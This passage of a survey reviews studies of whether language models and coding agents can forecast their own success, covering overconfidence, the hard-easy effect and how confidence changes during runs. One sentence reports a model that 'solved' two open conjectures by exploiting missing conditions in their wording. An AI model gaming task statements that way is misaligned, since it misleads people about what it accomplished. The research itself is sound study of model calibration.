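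Only the Claude models gained from treating tasks differently. In *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Krishnan and Fradkin warn against giving the Claude results much weight, because these models just happened to be less wrong on this set of tasks. The warning is fair for the models' average estimates, which could easily have been close to the pass rates by luck, but it is less convincing for Opus's gain from treating tasks differently.

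If k is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, then the effect of variation is 2ρk − k², which is at most ρ². Opus's effect of +0.071 therefore requires a correlation of at least 0.27. With 93 tasks, forecasts unrelated to the results would produce a correlation beyond 0.20 in either direction only about one time in twenty, so Opus probably had some sense of which repairs it would complete. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, though, because Opus was the best of six models. For Sonnet, the same calculation gives a minimum correlation of only 0.14, which could be due to chance.

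On the 92 tasks covered in an appendix to the MarketBench paper, nearly all of Opus's underconfidence came from the 21 SymPy tasks. Its average estimate of success on those was 68%, and it passed 86%. The overall figures imply that on the other 71 tasks its average estimate was 79% and it passed 80%. With only 21 SymPy tasks, the difference may be partly luck, but it shows that a small overall gap can include a larger error on one kind of work.

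### How bad is a negative skill?

Four of the six models scored worse than if they had always predicted their own average pass rate, but a user may not know that rate. A user with no information might give every task a 50% chance of success, which yields a Brier score of 0.25. All six models beat that score, though GPT-5-mini did so only narrowly, at 0.243. Opus had the best score, 0.147.

In practice, a user would often know something about the models' pass rates. These were so similar that someone who had tested only one of the six models could have forecast about 80% for all of them. That forecast would have scored better than the forecasts that Gemini and every GPT model made for themselves, and worse than those of the two Claude models.

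Even Opus's squared error was only 6% lower than that of a forecaster who knew only its pass rate. However, no forecaster could have brought the error close to zero, because results varied between runs.

### Short Python problems

Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident. The first of their three experiments used all 1,140 problems in BigCodeBench, each requiring one Python function. They gave these problems to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 and several versions of Claude Sonnet up to 4.5. For each problem, the model first estimated its chance of solving it as a percentage, then wrote the function in a separate conversation.

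Barkan and colleagues wanted careful estimates, so their prompt encouraged caution without directly telling the models to avoid overconfidence. They told each model not to solve the problem yet and warned that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". They then asked for the likelihood of a correct solution in a single attempt, answered with only a number. Even with this warning, every model's mean stated probability was above its pass rate.

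Sampling error matters less here than in MarketBench because, with 1,140 problems, the 95% margin on a pass rate is at most about 3 points. The prompt also mentioned that there was a single attempt, and the set-up was fixed at one reply without tools, which leaves less room for predictions based on better or worse tools than the model would get.

Barkan and colleagues then asked whether more capable models were less overconfident. They ranked the models within each family by average score on four tests: two of Python programming, one of graduate-level science, and one that included mathematics, law, engineering and health. Each Claude model was less overconfident than the one ranked below it. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

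Greater self-knowledge is only one possible explanation of the Claude trend. The gap between a model's forecasts and its results can shrink because the model lowers its forecasts, or because it solves more problems while its forecasts stay the same. BigCodeBench was one of the four tests in the capability score, so a model that solved more of its problems would rank higher and, if its forecasts didn't change, also appear less overconfident.

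AUROC helps somewhat here because it ignores how high or low the forecasts are overall. Most of the models ranked the problems better than chance. Most Claude models did this less well than several Llama and GPT models, but Claude was again the only family that appeared to get better at it as capability increased. This fits with MarketBench, where only the two later Claude models improved their forecasts by varying them from task to task. Because the two tests use different tasks, together they are somewhat stronger evidence than either alone, though neither shows what caused the improvement.

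A model doesn't need much self-knowledge to score an AUROC above 0.5, either. Barkan and colleagues compared the models they had tested up to that point and found that all of them had solved the same 271 problems and failed the same 193, which together make up about 40% of BigCodeBench. A model could do well on those problems by recognizing which ones are easy or hard for language models in general.

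### Terminal tasks and small models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), the most recent of these tests, covers three models with freely available weights, none from the three big American companies. Unlike the earlier tests, it uses tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal, such as configuring a server or processing a data file. GLM-5.2 is a large model and among the strongest open ones at this work. Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is a version of it with further training on terminal tasks.

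Each model saw only a task's instructions and estimated its chance of success before attempting the task. Suvarna and colleagues asked for each estimate five times and averaged the answers, then had the model attempt each task 32 times. They used the 100 tasks in TBLite and the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is harder.

| Model | Pass rate on TBLite | Gap in points | Pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gap in points |
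|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | +13 | 62.3% | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | +22 | 31.5% | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | +38 | 21.6% | +41 |

All three were overconfident on both collections, and the small models were the worst. Because the models attempted each task repeatedly, we can also check individual forecasts. On a task about logging in to a server with a token, Qwen gave itself an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 times. GLM-5.2 also gave itself 88% and passed 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%, so its forecast was close. On a task about registering a machine-learning model, Qwen gave a much lower estimate, 18%, and passed once in 32 attempts.

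Comparing Qwen with Tmax helps answer the question left open by the Claude trend, because Tmax is Qwen with extra training. On TBLite, Tmax's gap is 16 points smaller than Qwen's. Adding each model's gap to its pass rate gives a mean forecast of about 80% for Qwen and 77% for Tmax. Tmax's pass rate is 13 points higher, so most of the improvement in calibration came from doing the tasks better. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the smaller gap came from both a pass rate 10 points higher and a mean forecast about 7 points lower.

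The Brier scores on TBLite were about 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax and 0.40 for Qwen. Splitting the loss as before shows that nearly all of it again comes from the models' average forecasts being wrong. If each model had given its average forecast for every task, the skill scores would have been about −0.09, −0.20 and −0.59 respectively. The actual scores were roughly −0.06, −0.2 and −0.6. Suvarna and colleagues round their figures too much to tell whether GLM-5.2 gained anything from varying its forecasts, but none of the three models could have gained much.

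As with GPT-5.2, whether GLM-5.2 looks overconfident depends on the scaffold. Its mean forecast on TBLite was about 86%. When Suvarna and colleagues ran it three times on TBLite in another scaffold, terminus-2, it passed 84%, which would make its forecast almost perfectly calibrated. The small models would still have been overconfident by about 20 points or more in any of the four scaffolds, since their best pass rates were 58% for Tmax and 43% for Qwen.

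### Different tests, different directions

The GPT family was overconfident on BigCodeBench and underconfident in MarketBench. The prompts don't easily explain the difference, because only the BigCodeBench prompt, written by Barkan and colleagues, warned of a costly mistake, and that should have lowered the forecasts. OpenAI's later models may be more cautious, since the newest in the BigCodeBench experiment was GPT-5.1, while MarketBench used GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-pro and GPT-5-mini.

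Both tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its results can be compared without a difference in model version. It was overconfident on BigCodeBench and 1.6 points underconfident in MarketBench. This is limited evidence of a change in direction, because the MarketBench margin of error is 8.4 points, so Sonnet may have been mildly overconfident there too. Sonnet also had to answer without hidden reasoning on BigCodeBench.

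Kaddour and colleagues tested close relatives of the MarketBench models on SWE-bench Pro, where GPT passed only 35% of tasks, Claude 27% and Gemini 22%. Gemini was again the worst calibrated. GPT-5.2 had been the most underconfident of the six models in MarketBench, but a coding version of it, GPT-5.2-Codex, was overconfident on these harder repairs even before it started work.

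## Is the error a trait of the model or a result of how hard the tasks are?

The error depends on both the model and the difficulty of the tasks. Given the same tasks, some models predict higher chances of success than others. But whether a model's forecasts are too high or too low depends heavily on how many of the tasks it can do, so the same model family can underestimate its success on easy tasks and overestimate it on hard ones.

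MarketBench contrasts most sharply with the test that Kaddour and colleagues published in February 2026, which used 100 harder repairs drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. Each attempt could take about 15 minutes. A separate instance of the same model, given only the issue and the unrepaired code, estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Stated in MarketBench | Passed | Stated on SWE-bench Pro | Passed |
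|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.2-Codex | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 81% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |

Pass rates were 46 to 59 points lower on the harder tasks, but the models' stated probabilities of success differed much less. The average stated probability was slightly higher for GPT and Gemini, and about 12 points lower for Opus, less than a quarter of the fall in its pass rate. As a result, GPT went from 17 points underconfident on the easier tasks to 35 points overconfident on the harder ones, and Opus went from 4 points underconfident to 37 points overconfident. Gemini's overconfidence rose from 12 points to 77.

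If each model had predicted the same average success rate on SWE-bench Pro as on MarketBench, GPT would have overestimated its pass rate by 28 points, Opus by 50 and Gemini by 71. The lower pass rates alone would therefore have made all three models very overconfident.

Gaps of this size are too large to be due to chance. The 95% margins, calculated as for MarketBench, are about 9 points either way, so the 2-point difference between GPT and Opus may be only chance.

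Again, the models scored poorly mainly because their average forecasts were far from their actual success rates. Opus's Brier skill was about −0.7, roughly what it would have scored by giving its average forecast for every task. For Gemini, both figures are about −3.5. GPT-5.2-Codex gained a little by varying its forecasts, scoring −0.45 instead of −0.54. Opus ranked the tasks about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex did, with an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.62, while Gemini's was 0.53. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so it could rate almost no tasks as doubtful.

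Asking several models wouldn't have helped much. Kaddour and colleagues counted any forecast above 50% as a predicted pass. All three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### How comparable are the two tests?

The comparison is weakest for GPT because the two tests used different models, and GPT-5.2-Codex may give higher probabilities of success than GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro appear in both tests, so a change of model can't explain their results.

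Other differences affect all three. Fradkin and Krishnan gave the models only text, while Kaddour and colleagues let models read the code. Reading the code might make a model more confident, which would offset some of the drop in confidence that harder tasks should cause and make the models look less sensitive to difficulty than they are. The prompts and the working agents' scaffolds also differed.

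Faulty tasks explain some of the overconfidence, but probably not most of it. OpenAI judged roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks to be broken. If 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were impossible to pass, the pass rates on the other 70 would be 50% for GPT, 39% for Opus and 31% for Gemini. If the models' average forecasts were the same on those 70 tasks as on all 100, the forecasts would still be too high by 20, 25 and 68 percentage points.

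### The hard-easy effect

People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), describes it as greater overconfidence on hard sets of questions than on easy ones. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people answering general-knowledge questions were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they got more right.

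A forecaster doesn't need vanity or false modesty to show this effect. Suppose its mean stated probability follows the pass rate r only partly:

mean p = a + b × r

The gap is then a − (1 − b) × r. If b is less than 1, the gap grows as the tasks get harder. With a = 35% and b = 0.5, the forecaster states 80% on tasks it passes 90% of the time, which is 10 points too low, and 50% on tasks it passes 30% of the time, which is 20 points too high. It would look perfectly calibrated on a set with a pass rate of 70%.

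A small b can be sensible, because a forecaster that can't tell an easy set from a hard one should state something near its usual success rate on both. The ends of the scale also contribute, because any error in a forecast must be too low for a task that always succeeds and too high for one that always fails.

GPT and Opus fit the human pattern, since both were underconfident at a pass rate of 81% and overconfident at 35% or less. (Opus's 4 points of underconfidence could be chance.) Gemini was already overconfident at 81%, where a typical person would be underconfident, so it fits only in that its overconfidence grew as the tasks got harder. In the formula, b describes how much a model's forecasts respond to difficulty and a how high they start. Both could be traits of a model, but whether it is overconfident or underconfident on one set of tasks is not.

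In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by changing difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. They told a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked it to guess the person's age at death. The model also stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability for any guess.

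On the hardest version, with a margin of one year, 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. They tended towards underconfidence as the margin widened.

Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly overconfidence rose with difficulty. A score of 0 means roughly that a model's confidence moved one for one with the true odds, and a score of 1 means that it didn't move at all. The average was 0.17 for models sold as reasoning models and 0.73 for ordinary chat models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.09. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, and its stated confidence averaged 80% on guesses that were right 53% of the time. The reasoning models may have done better partly because several of the chat models were smaller or older.

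The test has limited relevance to self-prediction because a model that remembers some life tables can work out the odds without knowing anything about its own abilities. The prompt also states the margin of error, whereas the difficulty of a software issue is rarely so clear.

### Harder tasks within one test

Suvarna and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they used the same models, question and scaffold on two sets of terminal tasks. The drops in the mean forecast from TBLite to the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 are calculated from their pass rates and gaps.

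| Model | Fall in pass rate | Fall in mean forecast | Gap on TBLite | Gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 10.5 points | 8.5 points | +13 | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | 23.6 points | 21.6 points | +22 | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.4 points | 17.4 points | +38 | +41 |

Overconfidence grew on the harder set, as the hard-easy effect predicts, but only by 2 or 3 points. With about 100 tasks in each set, changes that small could easily be chance. The models' forecasts fell at least 80% as much as their pass rates, so these models responded to difficulty far better than the comparison of the two repair tests suggests, perhaps because the instructions for a terminal task contain more information about the work than a bug report does.

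However, the models' forecasts differed much less than their pass rates. On TBLite, Qwen's pass rate was 31 points lower than GLM-5.2's, but its mean forecast was only about 6 points lower. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its pass rate was 41 points lower and its forecast about 15 points lower. One explanation is that a model can estimate how hard a task is without accounting for its own weakness. This would explain both why forecasts fall on harder tasks and why the weakest model is the most overconfident, but three models are too few to establish it.

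In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) made tasks harder without changing the questions. The test used 41 questions about a made-up collection of financial documents. To answer whether a fund may add to a position, for example, an agent needs the investment rules in force on the relevant date, the clause limiting concentration and the fund's current value. In the "clean" condition, the agent received only the documents it needed. In the "buried" condition, it had to find them in the full collection. Six models answered every question three times in each condition.

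The models stated their confidence along with their answers, so they were not forecasting their success before starting the tasks. The means below are calculated from Sánchez's published confidence groups, and the gaps from unrounded figures.

| Model | Clean: stated | Clean: right | Gap | Buried: stated | Buried: right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 83% | +16 | 98% | 79% | +19 |
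| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 85% | +15 | 94% | 73% | +21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% | +2 | 88% | 81% | +8 |

Confidence fell by less than half as much as accuracy in all three models, and the gap between the two widened in all six models that Sánchez tested. Sampling error alone could explain the small fall in GPT's accuracy. Gemini's buried results also look slightly better than they should, because they leave out nine wrong answers for which it gave no confidence.

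GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for every one of its 123 clean answers. It was right 83% of the time, close to GPT-5.2's 81% in MarketBench, but its stated confidence was 98%, compared with 63% for GPT-5.2. Since the success rates were nearly equal, the hard-easy effect can't explain that difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence may have been higher because it is a newer model, because it was answering questions instead of repairing code, or because it had already produced an answer when it gave its confidence.

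Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from the grading. Sánchez found that the automatic grader rejected correct answers written in unexpected forms, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". A more flexible version of the grader changed 46 of the 1,468 answers from wrong to right. This raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average, but the errors affected some models more than others, and Sánchez declines to rank the models.

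### One hundred open conjectures

Problems that nobody has solved are at the hardest end of the scale. On 12 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra generated a list of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which combines geometry with differential equations, and an estimated probability that it would settle each one. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) then had the model work on the conjectures until 1 September. It could search the literature, run computations and use several instances in parallel.

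The main analysis excludes 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three had no clear true-or-false statement, and the model had "solved" the other two only by exploiting missing conditions in their wording. On the remaining 87, the model's mean forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only 9 (10.3%). All nine have proofs checked in the Lean language.

By its own forecasts, the model should have settled about 54 of the 87 problems. But with only nine solutions, the test's design guaranteed a gap of at least about 40 percentage points, because Khaitan and colleagues had asked for problems that the model gave at least a 50% chance. They also asked it to find 100 such problems, which might have encouraged it to raise its estimates to fill the list.

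Choosing problems by their forecasts creates a further bias. If a forecaster's estimates are noisy but correct on average over all conjectures, the conjectures with high estimates will include many that it has overestimated. It will therefore be overconfident about the problems it picks, so the 51-point gap doesn't measure how overconfident the model would be about problems a mathematician chose.

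Its forecasts still helped to rank the problems. The model settled 3 of the 61 conjectures it gave less than a 70% chance, and 6 of the 26 it gave a higher chance. The AUROC was 0.714, though with only nine successes a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.52 to 0.91. That range may be too narrow, because some of the solved problems were closely related and were solved by the same argument.

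The model put only one conjecture at 90%, and it reduced that problem to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove. Khaitan and colleagues repeatedly saw the model treat a plausible reduction as nearly a proof. A mathematician could reasonably use such forecasts to decide what to try first, but not to estimate how many results to expect.

### Size, reasoning effort and generation

If calibration were a stable trait of a company's models, it should stay similar across model sizes and generations. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The models gave an answer and the probability that it was correct, so this test again measures confidence in an answer.

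ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models in a generation are better calibrated, because their Brier scores are lower. But raw Brier scores also depend on accuracy, so the table adds Brier skill, calculated here from their figures:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | +0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.149 | +0.22 |
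| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | +0.44 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.117 | +0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71% | 0.133 | +0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | −0.48 |

On this measure, the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did as well as GPT-5. The comparison is rough because Nano refused to answer 19% of the time, often citing copyright, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. This credits a model with sensible confidence on the questions it declined. Larger Claude models did show higher skill, with each Opus beating the Sonnet of its time.

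More reasoning improved GPT-5's predictions only up to the standard setting. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Scores varied too much between runs to tell the last two apart.

Claude improved with each generation. Opus 4.6 was only slightly more accurate than Opus 4.5, but its skill was twice as high, so its confidence was more informative. We can't assume this of newer models in general, because Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation as Pro, had the worst of all 15 models.

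The benchmark also has one category that is an exception to the hard-easy effect. It asks for facts that a model has no way to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models were mostly underconfident on these questions, where the effect would predict the most overconfidence. They treated their answers as guesses and stated about 25% confidence, the chance of a random guess among four options, but they were right more often than that. Hard questions may cause overconfidence mainly when a model fails to detect that they are hard.

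### Which family labels hold?

GPT models were underconfident in some tests and overconfident in others. Three were underconfident on one set of fairly easy repairs, judged by their results with a strong scaffold. GPT-5.2-Codex was overconfident on harder repairs, and GPT-5.6 was overconfident both on conjectures and on document questions that it mostly answered correctly.

The claim that Gemini is overconfident has more support, but it fits Gemini 3 Pro better than the whole family. Gemini 3 Pro stated the highest probabilities on both sets of repairs, although it passed most of one set and few of the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no more overconfident than GPT-5.6 Sol on Sánchez's clean questions. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.086, so its average confidence differed from its accuracy by at most about 9 percentage points, because that gap can't exceed the ECE.

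Claude's good calibration disappears on hard repairs, where Opus 4.5 was as overconfident as GPT-5.2-Codex. The narrower claim that newer Claude models vary their confidence in a useful way is better supported. Opus 4.5 had the highest skill in MarketBench, and Opus 4.6 had the highest in ConfidenceBench, which fits the trend that Barkan and colleagues found among Claude models. It isn't unique to Claude, since the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had almost the same gaps as Claude Fable 5 on Sánchez's questions.

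These labels should not be applied to the current models without a new test. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results of this kind for GPT-6, Gemini 4, or Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The results for Fable 5 cover only the confidence it states with an answer, which may differ from what it would predict before starting a task.

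## Do the predictions improve once the agent has started or finished?

In most experiments the predictions improve little once an agent has started work, and some get worse. Confidence stated at the end of a run can be much more informative, but by then the agent has already spent the money.

Predictions should improve steadily as an agent works, because an agent that has read the code, reproduced the bug and run some tests has more evidence than one that has only read the bug report. Suppose an agent passes half its tasks and at first gives every task a 50% chance. If it uses the evidence well, its estimates should rise on the tasks it is going to pass and fall on the others, while their average stays at 50%, because the pass rate hasn't changed. If the average starts too high, it should fall to the pass rate. Useful evidence should therefore raise AUROC and shrink the gap between the average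 estimate and the pass rate, so a test of predictions made during the work has to check both.

### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues ran this test on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task, a limit that rarely mattered. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of resolving the issue with its remaining calls. After submitting its work, it gave a final estimate of whether its edits had succeeded. The researchers told the agents that the test was about the accuracy of these estimates, not success on the tasks. The ten models included five from OpenAI and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 twice because it ran both with and without reasoning.

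Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected predictions to improve as the agents became familiar with the tasks. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident, and it was still too optimistic. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

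For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually pass and more slowly on tasks they would fail. In an invented example, an agent's estimates after the first call might average 70% for its future successes and 65% for its future failures. Some calls later the averages might be 90% and 70%, making the two groups easier to tell apart. By the end they might be 92% and 89%, making the groups harder to tell apart than at the start. Barkan and colleagues kept the last estimate from each finished run in the calculation for all later steps, so the late fall isn't caused by easy tasks dropping out of the comparison.

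The late rise on failures may occur because an agent keeps working until its own checks pass. By the end, most runs then look successful to the agent, whether or not they will pass the hidden tests. Asking the agent to reflect on its submission significantly improved AUROC for several Sonnet models, but not to significantly above its starting level.

Reasoning didn't help either. The reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse on both overconfidence and AUROC, though Barkan and colleagues had thought that training in reasoning would encourage models to notice mistakes and correct course. In the closest comparison, GPT-5.1's AUROC increased as the work progressed with reasoning turned off, but not with reasoning at medium effort.

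### A second instance watches the run

Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate instance of the same model for an estimate 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each run on their 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Each time, the instance read the record of the work so far.

| Model (pass rate) | Stated at 25% | Stated at 50% | Stated at 75% | AUROC at the three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
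| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Here confidence fell as the work went on, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". It fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. This reduced GPT's and Gemini's overconfidence, while Claude's average estimate went from 31 points above its pass rate to 10 points below it, crossing it between the second and third estimates.

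That match would have been an accident, because the doubt had little to do with how the runs ended. Average confidence on successful runs stayed within 5 points of average confidence on failed runs throughout. Claude's estimates fell more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), so its AUROC dropped almost to the level of guessing. Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.64, but with only 22 successes, the margin of error is about 0.14 either way by the usual approximation.

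Claude's confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other. Differences in the tasks, the Claude models and the forecaster's position may explain this. In the first experiment, the working agent judged its own run from inside the conversation, with its earlier estimates in view. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate a SWE-bench patch as more correct when it appears in their own earlier turn than when they see it fresh, especially if the patch is wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticizing it.

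The watching instance had made no such commitment, and it was prompted to look for signs of confusion. It may also have mistaken unfinished work for work that was going badly, because a run stopped at 75% often has no complete patch.

### Reviewing the finished patch

Models can remain overconfident even when they review a finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues gave a fresh instance of each model the issue and the patched code. The instance could read and search the code but not run it, so it had no test results. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. Claude's average estimate was 61%, against a pass rate of 27%, and Gemini's was 77%, against a pass rate of 22%. The averages for GPT and Claude were within about 3 percentage points of their predictions before work began, while Gemini's had fallen from 99%.

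The reviews were also slightly worse at separating good patches from bad ones than the estimates made before the work. The table gives AUROC, with 95% ranges where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Model | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |
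| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |

The evidence that models predict success better from an unsolved issue than from the finished patch is suggestive at most. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from how hard the task was. But the ranges overlap almost completely, and no single difference is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues point out that all three differences go in the same direction. That would happen by chance one time in eight even if the results were independent, and they aren't fully independent because they share the same 100 tasks. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, AUROC rose significantly for four models, which is evidence against a general advantage for early estimates.

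Favoring their own work doesn't explain the models' optimism. In a small check with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own, at 91% versus 72%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewer to look for bugs, gaps and edge cases before giving an estimate, instead of asking whether the patch was correct.

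One of the patches was meant to make OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, return a particular identifier in its search results. It added the identifier to the list of fields that the site fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer saw a small addition that matched how the site handled other identifiers, and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that the function that assembles the output left the new field out, so users would never see it even if the search engine returned it. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

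Over all 100 tasks, this instruction reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini. Lower average confidence alone could explain this, because most of the patches were wrong. If the reviewers had found real faults, we would expect confidence to fall further on the bad patches. For GPT it didn't, which is why simple rescaling worked better than the new instruction. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on patches that failed and 8 on patches that passed, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. AUROC also rose for both models. But these differences could still be due to chance (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini), so the OpenLibrary patch illustrates the idea but may not show its usual effect.

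The estimates were still poor after looking for bugs. Claude's Brier score was 0.26, while always stating its 27% pass rate would have scored a better 0.20. Looking for bugs also cost more than twice as much, $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. Taking the lower of GPT's estimates from before the work and from the ordinary review gave a calibration error (ECE) of 0.32, almost as good as looking for bugs. For Claude, the same method gave 0.31, which was not as close to its result from looking for bugs.

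A related method seems to help with questions outside programming. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) had four models check the least certain claim in a draft answer before submitting the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this reduced overconfidence by 11 to 21 points. The answers also became more accurate, so some of the reduction came from better answers rather than lower confidence.

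### Why confidence can become useful only at the end

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tracked confidence over much longer searches for information. They tested five open-weight models on Humanity's Last Exam and on two sets of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls to search and read pages, and they stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at each step. Each model attempted every question eight times.

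Halfway through a run, the average AUROC of stated confidence was no higher than 0.60. It was still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, then rose to 0.85 at the last step. The early estimates were still weak when averaged over time or combined with measures of how uncertain the model was about its choice of words.

Li and colleagues explain this by "path switching", in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. One BrowseComp question asks for a school head who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for heads who became ambassadors, then for heads with a prize-winning student, and finally for both together. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these four searches. In the next step it found Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95% as it confirmed the answer. The low estimates were fair judgments of the searches it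 was about to abandon but poor predictions of the result. Li and colleagues counted switches by looking for phrases such as "try a different approach", and found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs.

Confidence became more informative after the last switch, on both easy and hard questions. For GLM-4.7 on the hardest group of BrowseComp questions, AUROC was 0.49 just before the switch and 0.74 five steps after it. But by then the agent was also nearer the end of its run and had more evidence, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of settling on a path from the effect of having more evidence.

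The wording of the question is a larger problem. In the main experiment, the agent estimated how likely the current step was to find relevant information, not how likely it was to eventually succeed. Li and colleagues tried two other wordings with one of the models and saw the same pattern, but both asked about the chance of success if the agent continued along its current path. Even a good answer to that question can be a poor guide to how a run will end if the agent later changes paths. A question that allows for a later change of plan, like the one Barkan and colleagues used, might have produced better early predictions.

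Coding may also differ from searching. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the AUROC for the three models that Li and colleagues tested was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. These figures are much better than those for GPT and Claude halfway through their SWE-bench Pro repairs. Li and colleagues suggest that early trouble is more likely to last in coding because a bad command leaves damaged files behind, while a bad web search leaves nothing. Path switching was also less common, appearing in half the runs.

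Calibration improved less than ranking. In the search tasks, mean confidence fell from 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the end, still about twice the success rate. Expected calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.34. A user could rely on the final confidence score to choose which answers to recheck, but not to estimate the probability that an answer is correct.

### Stopping a run that will fail

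If an agent could recognize early that a run would fail, it could stop and save the remaining cost. The break-even chance of success is still c/v, but c now covers only the remaining work, because the money already spent can't be recovered. If a repair is worth $10 and $1 of work is left, the buyer should stop only if the chance of success is below 10%. This threshold falls as the work proceeds and c shrinks, so stopping late in a run is justified only by an accurate forecast that success is very unlikely.

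The halfway confidence estimates in *Last Step Matters* were too unreliable for deciding which runs to stop. If a user had stopped every run with confidence below 80% at that point, 68% of the stopped runs would have failed anyway, compared with 62% if runs had been stopped at random. On those averages, the rule would also have stopped nearly half of the runs that would have succeeded. At the end of the run, 95% of the answers with confidence below 80% were wrong.

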